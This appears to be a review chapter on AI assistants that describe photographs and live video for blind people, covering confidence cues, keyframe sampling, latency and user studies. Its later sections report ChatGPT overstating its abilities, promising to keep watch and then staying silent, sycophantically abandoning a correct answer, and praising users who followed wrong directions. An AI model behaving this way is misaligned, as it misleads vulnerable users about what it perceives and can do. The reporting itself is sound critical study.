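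None of these results gives the overlap for everyday questions about photographs that blind people take, so no row of the table applies directly. The overlap also depends on the kind of error. Two models that misread a blurred eight-digit number will seldom produce the same wrong digits, so a match is fairly good evidence that the reading is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when both models have learned that chairs have four legs, because both will then report four legs on a chair that has lost one.

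Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If one answer is 100 mg and another is 200 mg, at least one is wrong. The user doesn't know which, but knows not to take the tablets yet. The variation summary's list of disagreements is therefore more useful than its list of agreements. One participant said the agreements made her feel "pretty secure", but the arithmetic doesn't support that much confidence.

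Percentages could make this worse. In the merged description, "marble (56%)" means that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, but a listener could easily mistake it for a 56% chance that the table is marble.

### Confidence, warnings and abstention

A description could also include the model's confidence. MacLeod and colleagues tested this with 100 blind and visually impaired people, each of whom judged ten tweets with captions. Some heard captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat". Others heard the same confidence expressed as a chance of error, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". Two other groups got versions in words instead of numbers.

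Stressing the chance of error lowered trust in captions that clashed with the tweet, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Expressing that chance in numbers or in words worked equally well. The effect was small, and it mostly helped where the mismatch had already hinted that the caption was wrong. Captions that fitted their tweets seemed slightly more helpful with the error wording, although one of these captions called two otters a "bear". The wording therefore didn't make people more sceptical of wrong captions that sounded plausible.

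A statement of confidence is also only as reliable as the score it is based on. The captioner was 98% confident that an alligator on a golf course was a horse. Current models differ widely in how confident they are when they are wrong. In Vohra and Xu's zooming test, Gemini 3.8 Flash was much more confident in its wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same statement of confidence from two apps can mean quite different things.

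Blind users disagree about whether they want statements of confidence. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person whose app had identified their cat as a rattlesnake, and who thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have given the mistake some nuance. Another said that a low score for a scanned document would be a sign to find a human reader. A third objected that the software has nothing to check its answers against. That is true for a single new photograph, but developers can test across many photographs whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and publish the result.

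One drawback of hedging is that people take its absence as a sign of accuracy. A participant in Chen and colleagues' variations study considered the description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it did not contain the word "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

General warnings that AI makes mistakes are weaker still, because they apply equally to every answer and don't help anyone decide which one to doubt. The captions given to the six Twitter users included both a general warning and a confidence phrase, but the users still explained the errors away.

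Abstention at least prompts many people to try again. Hong and Kacorri's app said "Don't know" 216 times, whenever its confidence was low, and in more than half of those cases the participant turned the object to show another side. But abstention doesn't remove errors made with high confidence. About a quarter of the names the app gave were wrong, and participants missed half of those errors. In Hildebrandt's article, the researcher Anders Søgaard argues that systems should signal uncertainty early enough for users to act on it. For a blurred label, that could mean giving the best guess, saying which digits are unclear, and suggesting how to retake the photograph.

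### Who should do the checking

Almost all of these methods leave the checking to the blind user, which Dey and colleagues object to. Their participants managed the risk by using AI for small things and asking a person about anything serious. That strategy depends on knowing in advance which questions will turn out to be serious. Some users are also tired of this work. One of those interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues didn't care why the AI got something wrong and just wanted the developers to fix it. Another said that giving feedback on errors is work and that companies should pay for it.

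Other users want to judge the risk themselves. After hearing how wrong some of the captions were, one of MacLeod and colleagues' participants still preferred more information, even if it might be wrong, because "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not". Another of the six preferred to have less information if she could rely on it.

Users' wish for control is a good reason for apps not to withhold everything doubtful, but it doesn't justify making users find the errors themselves, because they can't weigh a risk they don't know about. Comparing two apps by hand takes a blind person minutes, while software can run a second query and compare the doses or dates much faster. An app could give one short answer by default, warn the user only when repeated answers differ on something important, and provide the full comparison on request. It would still miss errors that appear in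 all the answers.

Dey and colleagues suggest a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, which could be turned on by the user or automatically based on context. Turning it on automatically seems better, because users may not recognize a high-stakes question when they ask it. The man whose seat number VisionPal misread had no reason to think the question was high-stakes until he was on the plane.

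## What a single frame leaves out and how keyframes are chosen

Most of the answers described so far were each based on one photograph. A still image used this way, to represent a scene, is called a keyframe. Users can take keyframes themselves, or software can select them from a video. For many everyday questions, a still image is a better choice than live video, even when the phone can send both.

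A still photograph can carry far more detail than a video frame, because systems that process video often shrink every frame to keep up. In *You Only Look Multiple Times*, Ben Abbes, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a video-captioning model called YoloMT on frames of 256 by 256 pixels. Small print that is easy to read in a close-up phone photograph would be only one or two pixels tall in such a frame, too small for any model to read. YoloMT is an extreme case because its developers designed it to run fast on modest hardware, but any system has to divide its processing among the frames it receives.

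A single image also takes less computation than video. At LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens per image, a minute of video at one frame per second would come to 34,560 tokens. An app that handles only one image can use the saved computation to cut it into tiles, or to run the same question several times and compare the answers. The user is usually standing still with a packet in one hand, so a few extra seconds do little harm.

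Privacy is also easier to manage with a single photograph. A photograph of a pill bottle shows the bottle and some of the table, while a minute of video taken while the user looks for it may also show the rest of the kitchen and anyone who walks through.

A photograph stays the same between questions, so a user can ask about the dose on a medicine label, then the expiry date, and then send the same picture to a second app or a relative. With live video, the camera may have moved off the label before the user asks a second question.

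### What a still loses

A photograph of a half-open door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. Someone halfway out of a chair could be standing up or sitting down. A model can guess from the pose, and its language prior lets it describe either motion fluently, but the picture doesn't show which one is happening.

YoloMT captured more movement when it could read earlier frames. It described a water lily opening and the camera moving around a parked car, but with only the current frame it described a flower and a car, mostly as still scenes. Some help depends entirely on movement. *VIABench* (2026), a set of test videos that blind people recorded, includes a task in which a model must predict and describe an upcoming event that matters for getting around, and a single picture gives it very little to base that prediction on.

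Earlier frames can also help a model identify what is in the current one. For *Describe Now* (Cheema, Seifi and Fazli, 2025), a study of descriptions for online videos, the researchers sampled one frame per second and sent them to GPT-4 Vision in batches of ten, without the results from the previous batch. In the second half of a cooking video, the model began calling the pork ribs chicken wings.

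A single frame has no sound. The user can hear the room, but a model with only a photograph can't connect the sound to the image, so it can't work out which of two people just spoke or which appliance is beeping. Software for recorded video has a similar problem. *ViDscribe*, a system that answers questions about online videos, failed most often on questions such as who said a line, because it looked only at nearby frames.

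A single frame also leaves out most of the user's surroundings. A typical phone's main camera covers about 70 degrees when held sideways and 50 when held upright, so an upright photograph shows roughly a seventh of the full circle around the user. *Video Question Answering for People with Visual Impairments* (2024) used a wearable 360-degree camera to record the whole circle. The user doesn't have to aim such a camera, but a person or a program still has to decide which part of the recording is worth describing.

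### How far things move before the user hears about them

Latency is the time between the capture of a frame and the moment the user hears about it. The scene carries on changing in the meantime, and anything that moves at a steady speed covers a distance of

$$\text{distance}=\text{speed}\times\text{latency}$$

If a description arrives 3 seconds after the photograph is taken, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 4.2 metres in that time, and a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved about 42 metres. "The road is clear" can therefore describe the photograph accurately but no longer be true when the user hears it.

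The user may be moving as well. If two people walk towards each other at 1.4 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 8.4 metres in those 3 seconds. A user who keeps walking at that speed will have passed a bench that was 3 metres ahead in the photograph.

*WorldScribe* (2024), a research system that describes surroundings through a phone camera, ran three models side by side because the more detailed ones were slower. Their average processing times give an idea of what the extra detail costs:

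| Model and output | Processing time | Walking person moves | Car at 50 km/h moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector, names only | 0.1 s | 0.14 m | 1.4 m |
| Small language model, short description | 2.87 s | 4.0 m | 40 m |
| GPT-4V, detailed description | 8.78 s | 12.3 m | 122 m |

These models date from 2024, and delays have fallen since. In *StateScribe*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the average latency of a phone-based system below 1.42 seconds. In that time, the pedestrian still moves 2 metres and the car 20.

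Speech adds its own delay. *TouchScribe* (2026) describes objects while the user handles them. On average, 5.4 seconds passed between a new gesture and the start of a brief description, 10.3 seconds for a detailed one, and 14.0 seconds for a comparison of objects. These delays include time spent finishing the previous description. A 40-word description then takes about 15 seconds to speak at an ordinary rate, so it should mention moving objects, such as cyclists, first because their positions go out of date soonest.

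WorldScribe tries to discard outdated descriptions. Before speaking one, it checks whether the objects in view, the phone's direction or the overall image still match the frame the description was generated from. Any one match is enough for the description to be spoken, so a description of someone who has just walked off could get through if the phone is still facing the same way.

None of this matters much for a tin of beans, which will be the same tin in 3 seconds or 30.

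### Street images from years ago

A model can describe a stored street photograph years after it was taken. *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) presents a prototype that describes such images to blind people before they travel. It passes street-level panoramas and map data from Apple Maps to GPT-4o. One mode previews a walking route in segments of 30 to 40 metres. In the other, the user states a purpose, such as looking for a quiet area to live in, then explores a neighbourhood by choosing a direction at each junction.

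Ten screen-reader users tried it. Nine were totally blind, and all worked for a large US technology company. They liked details that ordinary directions leave out. One learned from a sign that only authorised vehicles could use a street, which would explain why a taxi couldn't pick anyone up there. Another pointed out that a transparent bus shelter keeps a passenger out of the rain while still letting the driver see them.

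The researchers then compared more than 550 sentences from the descriptions with the images and map data. They rated 72% correct, 14% partly correct and 8% incorrect, and could not verify the other 6%. Of the errors, 40% were plausible details that weren't there, such as pedestrian signals at a crossing that had none. Another 19% were factual errors such as misread text, 16% were spatial mistakes such as left for right, and 16% were entirely invented objects, including a "Maintenance Yard" sign.

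One participant caught a wrong street name, Figueroa Avenue, because they knew the area, but people can't make that check in an unfamiliar place. Another participant said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal."

Those accuracy figures measure how well the sentences match the picture, which may no longer match the street. The researchers used the kind of thing each sentence described to estimate whether it would still be true. They judged that 79% of the sentences would probably stay true because they concerned buildings, streets or trees. Another 16%, such as those about how busy a place was, might stay true. The remaining 5% were probably already out of date because they described roadworks or a particular parked car.

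The paper's abstract combines the first two groups and reports that 95% of the descriptions concern stable elements. The 79% figure is safer, because a sentence about how crowded a pavement looked on one afternoon is not much use for planning a trip. If accuracy and stability were unrelated, only about 57% of sentences would be both fully correct and likely to still be true when the user arrived.

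Nobody in the study walked the routes to check these estimates, which matters because the images may be out of date. Jain and colleagues cite two analyses of Google Street View, from 2013 and 2019, that both found the images were two years old on average. Apple's images may be newer or older. One participant heard about a construction zone with orange barriers and had no way of knowing if it was still there. The researchers suggest reading out the date of the photograph, which would add only a short phrase and help users judge whether the barriers were likely to still be there.

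### What has changed since the last visit

Software can also compare old images with new ones to identify what has changed. Chang and colleagues surveyed 33 blind and low-vision people about changes in places they already knew. Of these, 28 had problems with temporary barriers near construction sites, and 26 mentioned clutter at home. One had walked into a metal bus shelter that had replaced a familiar bench.

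The user would learn about the shelter by asking for a description of the present scene, but people seldom ask about a route they think they know. During each visit, StateScribe stores one frame per second, along with depth measurements and the camera's position and direction. When the user returns, it finds the stored frame from the same viewpoint, compares it with the current one and announces the difference without being asked.

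The researchers tested StateScribe on 291 changes over 11 visits to the same places. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported changes that were real with the share of real changes that the system reported. StateScribe scored 83.1%, a live model with instructions to watch for changes scored 40.1%, and a model that received the full videos of the visits scored 27.4%. The model with the most footage did worst, which suggests that StateScribe's advantage came from matching the right pair of frames. The researchers acknowledge that StateScribe's design may miss fast motion.

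### Sampling at fixed intervals

A system that works from video must decide which frames to pass to the model. The simplest method is to take frames at a regular interval. The sampling rate is the number of frames the model receives per second. *NarrationBot and InfoBot* (2021), an early system for describing online videos, took about one frame every six seconds, partly to limit computing costs. StateScribe and YoloMT take one every second.

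How likely is this to catch something brief? Suppose that the software takes a frame every $T$ seconds and an event lasts $d$ seconds, with $d$ shorter than $T$. The event can begin at any point between two frames with equal probability. The next frame catches it only if it begins during the last $d$ seconds of the interval, because otherwise it is over before the frame arrives. Those $d$ seconds are a fraction $d/T$ of the interval. An event that lasts at least as long as the interval can't fall between frames, so

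$$P(\text{caught})=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{T}\right)$$

A system that samples one frame every two seconds has a 25% chance of catching an event that lasts half a second. The chance is 50% at one frame per second and about 8% at one frame every six seconds.

The same calculation applies to a single photograph of anything that repeats. If the fault light on a router comes on for half a second every two seconds, a photograph taken at a random moment has a 25% chance of showing it lit. Otherwise, "the light is off" correctly describes the photograph, but the user doesn't learn about the fault.

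Catching an event isn't the same as understanding it. To tell standing up from sitting down, a model usually needs at least two frames of the movement. The chance of getting two is

$$P(\text{two or more})=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{d}{T}-1\right)\right)$$

At one frame per second, the software captures two frames of a 1.5-second movement half of the time. At that rate it never captures two frames of a half-second movement, and it would need four frames per second to be sure of doing so.

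### Choosing the frames where most changes

Sampling a video at fixed intervals wastes frames on scenes where nothing happens. An alternative is to pick frames from the moments of greatest visual change, as *VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues, 2025) does to describe online videos for blind viewers.

Their software converts each frame from red, green and blue to LUV, a colour format that stores brightness separately from colour. It calculates the absolute difference between each frame and the one before, then averages these differences over a sliding window of 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames per second) to reduce the effect of flicker and camera noise. It keeps a frame when the average there is higher than it is immediately before and after.

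A made-up series shows how this works, with a window of 3 frames instead of 15. Someone switches on a lamp, and a little later a door slowly swings shut. The differences between successive frames are

$$0,\ 0,\ 3,\ 15,\ 3,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 0,\ 0$$

Each smoothed value is the average of a difference and its two neighbours, which leaves out the first and last positions:

$$1,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1$$

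The 7 is higher than the 6 on either side, so the software keeps the frame with the lamp. The door changes the picture by the same total of 21, in seven steps of 3 rather than the lamp's 3, 15 and 3. But the door's smoothed values rise to 3 and stay there, so none is higher than both of its neighbours and the software keeps no frame of the door. In real footage, small fluctuations would create peaks in that flat stretch, and the software might keep a frame or two from it, more or less by accident.

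The size of a change matters as well as its speed. The lamp brightens the whole room and produces a large difference, whereas a washing machine's display changing from 1 to 0 alters a few dozen pixels. A blind person waiting for the laundry needs to know only about the display. A camera worn on the chest has another problem because every step and turn changes almost the whole picture.

Forty blind and low-vision participants, six of them completely blind, compared VideoA11y's GPT-4V descriptions with ones by novice human annotators and preferred VideoA11y's in 180 of 200 comparisons. This is good evidence for the whole system but little evidence for the keyframe method, because the prompt also contained 42 guidelines for audio description and the generated descriptions were more than twice as long as the originals across the full collection.

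### Choosing by meaning or by the question

Software can instead look for changes in what the picture contains. WorldScribe takes a new keyframe when the phone has turned at least 30 degrees. It also runs an object detector five times a second and takes a keyframe when the same objects have stayed in view for five frames in a row, about one second. If the objects keep changing, it takes one about every two seconds. If the detector finds nothing, the app compares the current frame with the last keyframe so that it doesn't repeatedly describe a blank wall.

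Waiting for a stable scene avoids describing a blur of half-seen objects as the user turns around, but something that crosses the view in half a second may never trigger a keyframe. The detector also gives open and closed doors the same label, so a door closing may not register as a change.

With recorded video, viewers can also help choose which frames to examine. *SPICA* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits a video into scenes, each with its own keyframe. Viewers step through the scenes with the arrow keys and can explore the objects in any of them. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried this and found it easy to use. However, it relies on pausing the video, which isn't possible with a live scene such as a street.

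Once the user has asked a question, the software can search for the frames most relevant to it. A common tool is CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors, so that a picture and a sentence about the same thing are close together. *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used CLIP to pick a single frame for each question about first-person videos, on the grounds that the answer, often a piece of text, tends to appear at one moment.

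*EgoJev* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen frames can be more useful than a larger number of evenly spaced ones. On a set of questions about first-person video, a model got 59.6% right with four frames that EgoJev selected, and 51.2% with eight evenly spaced ones. With eight frames from each of two rival selection methods, it got 56.4% and 54.2%. EgoJev's search used the multiple-choice options, which a blind user's question wouldn't include, but it still beat both rivals without them.

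EgoJev searches a video by scanning thumbnails, so it can't find evidence that no thumbnail shows. This was the case for 54% of the questions, where the evidence typically lasted about 3 seconds. With a second, finer search, the share of these questions with at least one chosen frame within 8 seconds of the evidence rose from 45.7% to 54.6%, so the model still had to answer nearly half of them without one.

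An older frame causes another problem when the answer involves a direction. Suppose the clearest frame shows the keys on the left, but it is five seconds old and the user has since turned around. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its training data, which is based on videos that blind people recorded. It uses earlier frames for what an object is or how it has moved, and the last frame for where it is now. That seems right for any assistant, since "on your left" is useful only if it refers to the way the user is facing.

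### One frame, many frames, or more on request

In November, Ben Abbes and colleagues tested whether extra frames improve the answers. Each second, YoloMT writes a caption from the current frame and up to 16 earlier ones, keeping 64 tokens for the current frame and 16 for each earlier one. A separate language model then answers questions using only the caption. Adding the 16 earlier frames raised average accuracy across four sets of questions by 2.5 percentage points, to 45.5%.

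The researchers also scored the captions by how well their facts matched those in captions from a much larger model. They varied what YoloMT received:

| What YoloMT received | Caption score |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 52.7% |
| Current frame, repeated 16 times | 52.1% |
| Current frame and 16 earlier frames | 72.2% |
| Current frame and 16 frames from another video | 18.7% |

Repeating the current frame made no clear difference, so the improvement came from what the earlier frames showed, not from the extra processing. The 2.5-point gain on the questions is a better guide than the gain of nearly 20 points to how much the earlier frames help with ordinary questions, because the larger model had been told to describe the last 16 seconds and a caption from one frame was bound to miss much of that. Even those questions were about general videos, not footage from blind people.

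With the same number of tokens for the past, 16 coarse frames beat 4 detailed ones by 10.2 points on the caption score, so coverage mattered more than detail. This applies to questions about what happened. Detail would probably matter more for a question about small print, where 15 of the 16 frames add nothing.

Adding frames can also make a model perform worse. The model that YoloMT is based on lost 1.7 points when it received the earlier frames without the special training. *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) found something similar in larger systems. A model given a small window of recent frames beat recently published systems with elaborate memories, and adding memory often improved answers about the past but made the model worse at describing the present.

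This suggests fetching more frames only when the question requires them. *StreamScout* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. While the video runs, the system writes a short caption every 16 seconds and stores up to 64 frames. When a question arrives, the model receives the captions and the four latest frames, then either answers or retrieves more frames. The first retrieval adds up to eight frames, going back through the video at 32-second intervals. If those aren't enough, CLIP selects another 12 for their relevance to the question.

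Tests of an untrained version, using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, show what each step contributes:

| Frames available | Questions about the present | Questions about the past | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four latest | 77.2% | 52.1% | 66.4% |
| Latest and spaced | 77.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Latest and relevant | 76.4% | 58.6% | 68.8% |
| All three | 77.7% | 59.1% | 69.7% |

For questions about the present, the four latest frames were about as good as everything together. Scores on questions about the past rose 7 points, and nearly all of that gain came from frames chosen for relevance. By comparison, the same model scored 60.1% overall when it received up to 64 evenly spaced frames every time.

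Training the model to judge when it had seen enough raised the overall score to 76.6%. Nearly two-thirds of that further gain came from one group of questions that test whether a model invents things the video never showed. A simpler form of training reached 74.7% and cut the average answer time from the untrained version's 1.87 seconds to 1.04. Those times were measured on a data-centre processor and exclude network and speech delays.

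Zhang, Bi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what price was on a tag they saw earlier. A blind shopper might well ask that, and the system could fail to answer because it spreads its 64 stored frames roughly evenly over the video so far. After ten minutes that is one frame every 9.4 seconds, and a tag that was in view for 3 seconds has about a 32% chance of being in one of them. After an hour the frames are 56 seconds apart and the chance is about 5%. If no stored frame shows the tag, the system can recover the price only if one of its captions mentioned it. Had the shopper stopped to photograph the tag, the photograph would still be on the phone.

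## Live video assistants

A live video assistant is a voice assistant that talks with the user about a live camera feed. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both offer one on phones. The user starts a voice conversation, turns on the camera and can move the phone or the object between questions instead of taking a new photograph each time.

### How the feed becomes an answer

Outside developers use Google's Live API to build live assistants on Gemini. The sample program in Google's documentation page *Send audio and video streams* sends the model video as a series of still images. It takes a frame from the camera, shrinks it to 768 by 768 pixels, sends it as an ordinary image file, and waits one second before taking the next. It sends sound from the microphone separately and continuously.

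Both go into a memory that holds 128,000 tokens. According to Google, video with sound fills it in about two minutes, and sound alone in about 15. The session then ends unless the developer has set the server to compress older material. Details from early in a long session may therefore be gone when the user asks about them. When the user stops talking, the model answers aloud from what is in memory. The user can interrupt at any point, and the app then discards the rest of the answer.

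Google warns developers that one frame per second is too slow for fast-changing video, such as high-speed sports. Traffic at a junction can change just as fast.

Frame size also limits what a model can read. If a 768-pixel frame covers 30 cm of table, small print with capitals 1.5 mm tall is less than 4 pixels high. The models in Vohra and Xu's test needed slightly more than that to read even half of the codes, so a model that can read a label in a photograph may fail to read it in live video until the user brings the phone much closer.

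These figures are for the developer service, and the Gemini app may use different ones. OpenAI's help page gives no frame rate for ChatGPT. As of late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the newest voice option, Live, can listen and speak at the same time and accepts still photographs during a conversation, but it doesn't support video. To share the camera, a subscriber has to switch back to Advanced, the previous voice mode.

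### A continuous feed without continuous attention

A model may receive a video frame every second without checking it for anything. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) explain in *(Computer) Vision in Action* that most voice agents wait for the user to stop talking before they speak. A person walking into the picture doesn't trigger a reply, because nobody has spoken.

Blind users noticed this within a day or two of ChatGPT's video launch in December 2024. In *Like buses, they all turn up at once* (2024), a thread on AppleVis, a forum for blind Apple users, one person had asked ChatGPT to speak up when somebody came into the frame. ChatGPT agreed, but said nothing when the user then stood in front of the camera. Another user concluded that you couldn't use it to hail a taxi. A third complained to OpenAI and posted the support desk's reply, which suggested more specific prompts and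 better lighting. Neither would help if the assistant checks the picture only when someone speaks.

Google offers developers a setting called proactive audio, which its *Gemini Live API overview* describes as control over when the model responds and in what contexts. This doesn't necessarily mean that a change in the video can trigger a reply.

### Eight people and nine scenarios

The most detailed account of blind people using one of these products is *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, a University of Michigan study by Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025). The researchers gave ChatGPT's live video to eight people, six of them blind and two with low vision, for two hours each. Participants held a phone with a clip-on guide that helped them find the mute button, so they could talk to the researchers without ChatGPT responding. Two researchers walked with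 them and stepped in when needed for safety.

| Task | What was in front of the participant |
|---|---|
| Describe a souvenir cup | A cup with colourful pictures and text |
| Compare two spice bottles | Chilli-lime seasoning and oregano |
| Sort four spray bottles by brand and scent | Two identical bottles, and two of another brand in different scents |
| Find the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories | Three chocolate bars and three cartons |
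| Find an umbrella in a room | The umbrella, folded on a table |
| Find the stairs or lift | A hallway with both about 20 feet to the left |
| Describe a building's interior to tell friends about later | An atrium with spiral stairs and a skylight |
| Find a sheltered bench outdoors | Benches at the entrance of the next building |
| Describe the surroundings to a rideshare driver | Buildings, swings, pavements and a distant car park |

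The researchers wanted to watch people use the assistant and didn't expect everyone to finish every task, so the study gives examples but no success rates.

ChatGPT did best with stationary objects in clear view. A man who couldn't make out the print held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa. ChatGPT read 70%, 55% and 65% from the labels and correctly picked the 70% bar. When another man wanted a bar's label read, ChatGPT asked him to angle it to reduce the glare. He didn't know how, so it told him to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that the view had improved, and read the label. Users of Be My AI had complained that it told them a photograph was unclear but not what to change. In this live video session, the correction took a few seconds.

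Conversation also helped a woman with some sight in one eye find a building's entrance. ChatGPT mentioned glass doors, which she couldn't see, so she asked for another landmark, and it directed her to a bright area. She walked towards the light, listening for people coming in, and reached the door.

### Promises to keep watch

One man told ChatGPT that he would rotate a spice bottle and asked it to say when it could read the main label. ChatGPT replied that it would. He turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing, so he guessed that the label was unreadable.

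His guess was reasonable but may have been wrong. When an assistant is silent, the user can't tell whether the object hasn't appeared or the assistant isn't watching. With a spice bottle, this wastes a minute. But another participant asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in the way, and someone who trusts it to do so could take silence for a clear path.

All eight people tried to get running descriptions, and none succeeded. Six asked ChatGPT whether it could do this, and it said yes. One man suspected that it wasn't taking pictures continuously. ChatGPT told him that it could describe what it saw as he moved, without being asked specific questions. It gave one description, then said nothing as he panned the camera around the room. "See? It's lying to me," he said. ChatGPT also told him that it could hear the sound around a building, but when he questioned this, it said that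 it couldn't process sound. Asking an assistant what it can do is therefore a poor test. It is better, and takes about as long, to ask it to announce when it sees something harmless, such as your own hand.

Participants resorted to repeating their spoken questions, in effect taking another photograph each time. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before ChatGPT found it.

### Directions, memory and agreement

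All eight participants said that ChatGPT's directions were inaccurate or unclear, and the researchers agreed that most were. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, but the video shows none. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, and when she asked why, it said this was typical of buildings.

Some of ChatGPT's answers reflected its language prior, meaning what is typical, rather than what the camera showed. In the umbrella search, it suggested looking in the bed and on a coat rack, though the room had neither. When a woman asked about the calories in the juice cartons, it said 150 to 170 was typical and told her to check the label, but the cartons in the study had 35 or 100. A woman who asked for the ingredients of two spices was told what such spices usually contain. When she asked ChatGPT to check the bottles, it gave much the same list, then asked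 whether she could read the label herself. The ingredients were on a side of the bottles that she hadn't shown, and ChatGPT never told her to turn them round.

Several people told ChatGPT they were blind, but it still asked whether they noticed any signs. It advised one woman to ask someone nearby. She thought this advice might make a blind person feel dismissed, since people often prefer not to reveal that they can't see.

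ChatGPT also lost track of where people had been. It suggested that two women looking for the umbrella go back to places they had already searched. Outdoors, it told people to turn round when they had already done so. A short memory could cause these mistakes, but so could a long one that stores pictures without recording the camera's position or direction.

The clearest case of sycophancy involved a woman holding two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit. ChatGPT named the scent correctly. She asked whether it was sure it wasn't peppermint citrus, and ChatGPT replied that if the label gave that name, it must be right. When she asked what the label said, ChatGPT told her that the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". She then asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and ChatGPT apologised for misspeaking.

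Her question about the label was neutral, but the wrong name was already in the conversation. Someone using a photo app can ask again in a fresh chat. In a live session, the user has to end the call and start a new one, which few people would think to do while holding a bottle in each hand.

ChatGPT's encouragement made its errors harder to notice. It told people that they were almost there or doing great while they followed wrong directions. One woman worried that she might hear this just before stepping off an edge. Another participant said he would "rather to have no information at all than misleading information".

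When the camera came on, ChatGPT displayed a warning against using it for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. The warning disappeared quickly, and screen readers couldn't read it.

The participants were careful anyway. They traced walls and tables with their hands indoors, relied on a cane in hallways, and mostly asked ChatGPT for information that neither could give them, such as what signs said. The study used ChatGPT as it was in early 2025. Video still runs on what OpenAI now calls the previous mode, but the company may have changed the underlying model, so some of these failures may have eased.

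### A volunteer and a voice agent look for the same stain

Rudaz and colleagues filmed a blind Danish woman, whom they call Laura, after she had spilled liquid on her bed and couldn't tell where it had stained the blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode with video, then called a volunteer through Be My Eyes.

With ChatGPT, the same sequence occurred four times. It reported that the area looked clean, Laura moved the phone and pushed clothes out of the way, and then she asked about the new spot and held the phone still for the answer. In one reply, ChatGPT told her she was "good to go". It never asked for a different angle or suggested where to look next, and she didn't find the stain.

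The volunteer couldn't see a stain at first either. But when Laura's hand came into view, the volunteer told her, without being asked, to back up a little. The volunteer then had her touch the phone's camera and put her hand on the blanket directly beneath it. Now both knew where the centre of the picture was, so "move your hand to the right" meant the same thing to each of them. Laura moved her hand, the volunteer said "right there", Laura scratched at the spot, and the volunteer confirmed it.

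This case involves only one woman and one blanket, and the order could have mattered, because Laura had already searched part of the bed when she made the call. Each of ChatGPT's answers may have been true, if the stain was out of view each time, but ChatGPT had no way to find the stain unless Laura planned the search. In the Michigan study, ChatGPT gave advice about glare, so it can guide a camera in reply to a question about a label, but it couldn't react to Laura's hand.

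### WorldScribe and StateScribe

Ruei-Che Chang, who led the ChatGPT study, had earlier led the work on WorldScribe (2024), which was meant to provide the running commentary that ChatGPT's users later asked for. WorldScribe describes what is in view without being asked each time, briefly while the view is changing and at more length when it settles. Users can specify what interests them. But the system treats each view largely on its own, so it captures little of how the places it describes fit together.

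StateScribe, which announces what has changed since the user's last visit, keeps a record of places. The results from Chang and colleagues show what unprompted speech would be like without such a record.

The plain live model in the comparison was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The test recordings contained 291 real changes and lasted about an hour and a half, judging by the number of frames. The plain model made 1,558 announcements, roughly 18 a minute, and 72% of them were wrong. It often announced that somebody had removed an object when the object had only gone out of view. StateScribe made 444 announcements, about five a minute, of which 82 were wrong and 126 were correct but repeated earlier announcements.

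The two also differed in the accuracy of their directions, which StateScribe gives as positions on a clock face, with each hour equal to 30 degrees. On footage recorded by blind and low-vision participants, the plain model was off by 2.58 hours on average, or about 77 degrees, so an object straight ahead could be described as nearly at the user's side. StateScribe was off by 0.27 hours, or about 8 degrees. Its software calculates the object's position from the iPhone's depth measurements and tracking of its own position, instead of relying on the language model for the direction. Poor directions were the most widespread complaint about ChatGPT in 2025, and a plain 2026 model still had the problem, so better sensing looks like a more promising remedy than a better prompt.

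Nine blind and low-vision people then used StateScribe in a shared office, a mock grocery and a courtyard while researchers moved things around. They identified 83% of the changes in each indoor setting and 90% outdoors, where bad weather limited the test to four people. StateScribe remembers a place, but it still depends on where the user points the phone. When researchers took a shopping trolley out of the grocery aisle, participants noticed only half the time, because they had been pointing the phone at the shelves.

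Some participants also found StateScribe too talkative. One didn't want to hear about a chair that her or his cane had already found.

### Guided Vision

In October, Google launched Guided Vision, a version of Gemini's live assistant for blind and low-vision people on Android phones. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that the assistant describes the surroundings, takes follow-up questions and gives spoken directions for aiming the camera, such as "pan right", "tilt down" or "step back". Suggested uses include reading tiny labels, identifying the controls on an appliance and finding a dropped earbud. Users can turn it on from TalkBack, so they don't have to find a button on the screen.

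The spoken directions address part of the problem Laura had with her blanket. She had to work out every camera movement herself, whereas Guided Vision can direct a user to get a better view. Detecting her hand and using it as a landmark would require much more than telling her to step back. The directions also don't guarantee that Guided Vision will speak when something appears after saying it will, but a user can easily test this at home.

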